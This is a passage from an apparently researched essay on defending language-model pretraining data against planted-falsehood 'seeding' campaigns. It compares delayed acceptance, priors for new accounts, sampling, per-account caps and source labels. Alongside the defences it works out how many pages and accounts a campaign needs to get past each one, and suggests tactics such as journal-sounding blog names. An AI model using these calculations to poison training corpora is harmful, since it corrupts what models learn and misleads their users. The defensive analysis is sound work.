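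Li and colleagues assumed that sources don't copy from each other and never make errors on purpose. Both assumptions fit careless Wikipedia editors much better than a seeding campaign. A confidence bound protects against a small sample that looks good by luck, but it does little against an account with 40 fluent pages that were all written to pass.

### Delayed acceptance

The remedies so far mostly require more pages, which a language model can easily write. A builder can also require a longer history. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that defences shouldn't depend on the number of planted samples, because an attacker can always add more. They measure an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration.

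Wang and Feizi's defence trains a series of models on successive periods of data and takes a vote among the latest ones. If five models vote, an attack that began in the last two periods can affect only two of them. If the other three agree, the attack cannot change the answer, however many samples the attacker planted. They designed the defence for classifiers and tested it on news headlines. It would be far too expensive for a large language model, because even one training run costs a great deal.

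A corpus builder can apply the same idea by holding back recent text. The builder would record when a crawler first fetched each page, wait six months, and then check that the page and its account still existed. A campaign that began less than six months before the corpus closed would contribute nothing, even if it had published a million pages. A builder with a twelve-year archive would give up only the newest 4% of the period it covers, and honest newcomers would wait as long as everyone else. The delay would do more harm to a model that needs recent news or documentation for new software.

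The rule works only if the attacker can't set the dates it uses. Many blog hosts let writers put any date on a post, so the builder should use the date the crawler first saw the current text instead of the date printed on the page. The date the crawler first saw the address isn't enough, because an attacker could publish harmless pages, wait six months and replace their contents.

Delay and a low newcomer prior stop different campaigns. Posts from Secondary Infektion's single-use accounts could sit unnoticed on a neglected forum for years, so a delay would eventually admit them, but a prior of 0.55 would keep them out. The University of Zurich's accounts averaged more than 50 comments each and would probably have been admitted under any prior in the table. But the moderators exposed the experiment within six months of its start, so a builder who held the comments for six months and then checked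 the accounts would have found them banned.

A low prior for new accounts would not have stopped Jia Tan, the account behind the xz backdoor, because its long record of useful patches would have outweighed the prior. Holding text back for six months would have kept the backdoor out, since it became public about five weeks after its release, although the discovery was largely luck. Such a delay helps when someone else finds the deception in the meantime.

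## How a reputation changes what the model learns

After scoring the sources, a builder can remove a low-scoring source's text, sample it less often, or cap how much any one source contributes. The builder can also keep all the text and put each source's name in front of its text, so that the model can learn which sources are useful.

### Removing text

Of these uses, only removal guarantees that the model never trains on a source's pages. It also loses the most good pages when the score is wrong.

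Removing ordinary junk may help less than builders expect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on raw Common Crawl text with models trained on filtered versions. A filter for English left 28.2% of the tokens, and a filter for repetition left 45.3%. At one billion parameters, training on the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss, meaning the best text prediction. The experiment used ordinary web text, so it is not evidence that planted falsehoods are harmless. Low loss also doesn't always mean that a model answers questions well.

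Removal works better when a program can recognise what it should remove. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data to make models worse at medicine. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power. Removing individual tokens harmed medical ability as much as removing whole documents, and harmed other abilities less. This supports removing text in small pieces. However, a classifier can recognise medical text by its vocabulary, but it can't recognise false claims that way, because a false claim about a peptide uses the same words as a true one.

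A builder can also add good text instead of removing bad text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to a training corpus. Also filtering out existing discussion of AI helped only slightly more, and that extra gain shrank after the model was trained as an assistant. The experiment measured the model's behaviour, not its factual beliefs. But for a subject that reliable sources have barely covered, adding a few good pages might achieve more than trying to find every planted one.

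### Sampling a source less often

Suppose the builder takes a random sample of 20,000 pages from the invented platform's 2,000,000. Each page has a 1% chance of selection, so on average the sample includes about 2.5 of the campaign's 250 pages. About one sample in twelve includes none of them. The campaign would have to publish roughly 25,000 pages to get 250 into the sample.

The sample also discards 99% of the honest pages, so seeded pages still make up about one in 8,000 of the pages that remain. Sampling a whole platform therefore protects the model only if the number of seeded pages matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues found that it does for backdoors, but their result may not hold for claims that compete with honest text.

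A model has more trouble learning true facts when it sees them less often. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts the models stored. The models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about half as much when each appeared 100 times. A model could also learn a fact less well if the fact appears mainly on one platform and the builder samples that platform lightly.

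Sampling by account removes fewer pages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accounts with fewer than ten pages wrote 200,000 of the platform's pages. Keeping one in ten of those removes 180,000 pages, or 9% of the platform, and a campaign that uses such accounts has to publish 2,500 pages. Keeping one in ten pages from every account would also force the campaign to publish 2,500 pages, but it would remove 90% of the platform. The campaign can avoid the account rule by writing at least ten pages from each account.

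A builder can also use the score as the sampling rate. An account scoring 0.59 then loses only slightly more text than one scoring 0.61, and a campaign has no cutoff to aim for. But this rule is weaker against low-scoring accounts. A cutoff of 0.60 would exclude an account scoring 0.42, while sampling would keep 42% of its pages, so the campaign could place 250 pages by publishing about 600.

### Capping what each unit contributes

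A cap sets a maximum number of pages per unit. If a unit has more, the builder randomly selects which pages to keep. A cap of five pages per account forces the campaign to hold 50 accounts. This table compares several caps on the invented platform, assuming that the campaign spreads its pages as well as it can.

| Cap | Most honest pages the builder can keep | What the campaign needs to place 250 pages |
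|---|---|---|
| 5 per account | 500,000 | 250 pages from 50 accounts |
| 1 per account | 100,000 | 250 pages from 250 accounts |
| 50 per community | 250,000 | About 2,000 pages across all 5,000 communities |
| 20,000 for the platform | 20,000 | About 25,000 pages |

The account cap of five can keep 25 times as much honest text as the platform cap. It still removes at least three-quarters of the platform, and the loss falls on the people who write most. The campaign doesn't have to write any extra pages to get around the cap, and 50 phone verifications would cost about five dollars at the average British price.

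A cap on pages per account is much more effective when the builder also gives new accounts a low starting score. With the prior of 0.30 from the previous section and no cap, ten accounts could place all 250 seeded pages by publishing 850 pages in total. With a cap of five, the builder draws five pages at random from each account, and most of those will not be seeded.

Suppose an account publishes five seeded pages and the 20 ordinary ones it needs to pass. The builder draws five of these pages, and on average one is seeded. The campaign now needs 250 accounts and 6,250 pages, and no other mixture reduces the number of pages much below 6,000. This protection depends on the classifier giving the seeded pages low grades. If it grades them 0.90, 50 accounts with ten seeded pages each are enough.

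### Labels and low-quality text

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on a mix of useful text and junk. One-eighth of the training tokens came from biographies whose facts each appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so most of those facts appeared once or never. These models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without junk. The gap shrank to a factor of three when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and to 1.3 at 1,000 appearances.

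The team then put a special token in front of every useful biography. At 100 appearances, junk now reduced the knowledge stored by a factor of two instead of 20. At 300 appearances, the models stored as much as models trained on 100 appearances without junk. Nobody had told the models what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of each page would work the same way on real text, and a model could find the knowledge-rich sources by itself.

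In this experiment, "useful" meant that the same facts were repeated. It didn't mean they were true, since all the biographies were invented. This definition fits seeding poorly because a campaign also repeats its claims. If a campaign's pages had their own label, they might look more like the useful biographies than like the junk. The team also found that highly repetitive junk didn't harm the learning of other facts, but they didn't test repeated claims that contradict those facts.

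### Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried source labels on real web pages. Their method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each page begins with the word "URL" and the page's host, such as en.wikipedia.org. The training process adjusts the model only for its predictions of the page's text, not of the label.
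2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the pages have no labels, so that the model also works on unlabelled text.

The main experiment trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. Its average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning was 56.7, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters gained 0.6 points, and one with 600 million gained 0.2. Leaving out the cooldown reduced the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score to 50.3.

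The team then varied the label:

| Label | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Top-level domain | org | 56.2 |
| Host, for the most common 0.2% of hosts only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Host, for the most common 2% of hosts only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Host | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Random code for each host | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
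| Topic chosen by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little here, because the team trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, it repeated the last tenth of one unlabelled run on three different sets of text, and the average scores varied by about 0.1. Repeating whole runs would probably have shown more variation.

The random codes did as well as the real names, so labels evidently help as long as pages from one source share a mark. A builder who wants to label accounts could therefore replace each username with a meaningless code. This would not make the data anonymous, because the same code would appear in front of everything a person wrote and a model could still link the posts.

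Another weakness of readable names is that their words can affect a model's output even when the name is unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues found that they could steer a finished model by putting an address in front of a question. On a test of common sense, the model answered 60.9% of the questions correctly after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after the address of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also raised the average score. A campaign could therefore pick a blog name that sounds like a medical journal. Nobody has tested whether such a name makes a model learn more from the page, but replacing names with random codes would remove the opportunity.

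### Later tests of source labels

Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent benefits. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but about equally good with longer prompts. Models trained with labels seem to get less practice at working out from a few words what kind of text they are reading.

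In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. For the labelled model, they put the full URL in front of 90% of the text and mixed in the other 10% without URLs throughout training. When the test prompts included five worked examples, the labelled model reached the unlabelled model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Without the examples, the two models scored almost the same (46.9 for the labelled model and 46.7 for the unlabelled one).

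The same team could not reproduce MeCo's gains. The team's version scored 46.7 with five examples, the same as the unlabelled model. The team names differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons. It also found that combining the address with a coarse quality grade cancelled the benefit of the address.

Some of the same researchers then split the address into parts. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, report these averages over nine tests:

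| Label | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| "https://" only | 46.6 |
| Path only | 46.9 |
| Host only | 47.2 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Quality grade, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality grade, two digits | 47.3 |

The host and the path each helped a little, and together they helped more. The full address also made the training text easier to predict, which the team attributes partly to copying. The path often contains the page's title, so it gives the model some of the words that follow. Easier prediction of this kind doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the source.

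### What a model can learn about one author

With MeCo's labels, every Reddit thread would begin with www.reddit.com. A model could learn from this what Reddit text is usually like, but the label doesn't distinguish fern_and_fig from an account opened an hour ago. If honest writers' posts led the model to treat the label as a sign of reliable text, the campaign's pages would benefit too. On Blogspot, the same rule would give each blog its own label.

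Labeling documents with their full URLs instead of just the host would also identify the community on Reddit and usually the owner on GitHub, with no extra work. Labeling each Reddit account would require usernames, which text extraction normally discards. No published pretraining experiment appears to have tried account labels, so their value has to be judged from tests of host labels.

Those tests give some reason to expect that labels for small sources help. The most common 2% of hosts in Gao and colleagues' corpus had more than about 100 documents each and supplied 65% of the text. When the team replaced the names of all other hosts with "unknown", the average score fell from 56.7 to 56.3, so those names were probably helping. The invented platform's communities average 400 pages, which is above that threshold, but its accounts average 20.

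When an account has only one or two pages, the model sees its label too few times to connect it with anything except those pages. At best, the model memorises the label and page together. A builder could label an account's first ten pages with its community and use the account's own code only after that, as with back-off.

Putting the account's score in the label would avoid the problem of rare names. The model would see a label such as "42" in front of pages from thousands of accounts, and could learn what the number implies even for an account with only one page. *Beyond URLs* found that two-digit quality grades helped about as much as host names, while three coarse levels didn't help. Those grades described the educational value of each page's text, so a score for an account's record might work less well. The label would also repeat any mistake in the score.

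Some indirect evidence suggests that source labels help a model recognise authors. Researchers trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity to identify which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article. The classifier did better when the model had trained with web addresses as labels than with no labels. This shows that the model had picked up more about writing style, but not that it would learn whom to trust, because the labels named websites and pages.

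A label for the whole page also gives planted comments the wrong source. A stranger's comment under a newspaper article would be labeled with the newspaper's name, which may be worse than no label. To avoid this, the builder would have to separate the comments and put a new label in front of each one.

### Labels on unreliable sources

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of labels on false text in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string. Other documents, called definitions, linked each string to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra.

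Every definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings too. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag contradicted them. The experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on the tagged definitions together with the questions and answers.
2. It trained on definitions of new strings, with both tags but no questions. The team then asked about the new strings.

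The model answered better when the new definition had the reliable tag. The effect was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

In another version, the team made the tags less dependable. When each tag was right only half the time, the model learned nothing from it and relied on whether a definition agreed with the questions and answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they influenced the model more than this agreement did. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

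If 95% of a platform's pages were accurate, a label for the whole platform would have a similar record. If pretraining works like this experiment, the model would then learn a planted falsehood from that platform more readily than a true statement from a source with a bad record.

In the same experiment, when asked directly which person a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this, and the effect disappeared when they trained on everything in one stage. If it happened in pretraining, a new account with a new label would start with too much credit, so labels alone can't reliably replace the caution of giving newcomers a low starting score.

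The model could learn which tag was unreliable only because other text contradicted the definitions. Seeding campaigns often choose subjects that little other text covers, such as the narrow questions about Kremlin claims in Alyukov and colleagues' audit. On such subjects, a model would have no evidence that the tag was unreliable.

These results all come from further training on an artificial dataset. No published experiment appears to have trained a model from scratch on labelled web pages that include planted falsehoods. Gao and colleagues also did not study whether the effects of labels survive instruction tuning.

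Prompting experiments suggest that models make poor use of even explicit warnings. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions, each with a prediction from a source of stated accuracy. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and one that is right 0% of the time rules out the option it names. Both models still shifted substantially towards the predicted answer in each case.

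In *Whose Facts Win?*, 13 open models preferred claims attributed to governments or newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from the less credible sources reversed the preference. These experiments tested text that models read while answering, and training may work differently. But if repetition can also outweigh a source label during training, a builder who uses labels would still need to cap how often any one party can repeat itself.

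### Comparing units of trust on one platform

No published pretraining experiment appears to have scored one platform's text separately by host, section, account and document, then compared the resulting models. The closest is the study of GitHub stars by Ben Allal and colleagues, which also tested a rule for single files based on the ratio of comments to code. This table shows the share of problems each model solved at the first attempt on HumanEval, a standard programming test.

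| Language | Star minimum for the repository | Comment ratio of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 8% | 11% |
| JavaScript | 8% | 12% |
| Python | 10% | 14% |

The unfiltered Java model solved 10%, so the file rule may have helped slightly. The file rule also did better in all three languages on a second test. These results favour filtering by the smaller unit, but the star rule also differs in measuring popularity rather than a property of the text, and it removed most of the data.

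A fair comparison would use the same page grades for every unit, keep the same number of pages each time, and mix in a known set of pages containing planted claims. It would then measure each model's ordinary ability and how often it repeats those claims. Each of Gao and colleagues' main models took roughly two days to train on 32 graphics processors, so a university group could train one for each unit. Finding a corpus that still has its account names would probably be harder.
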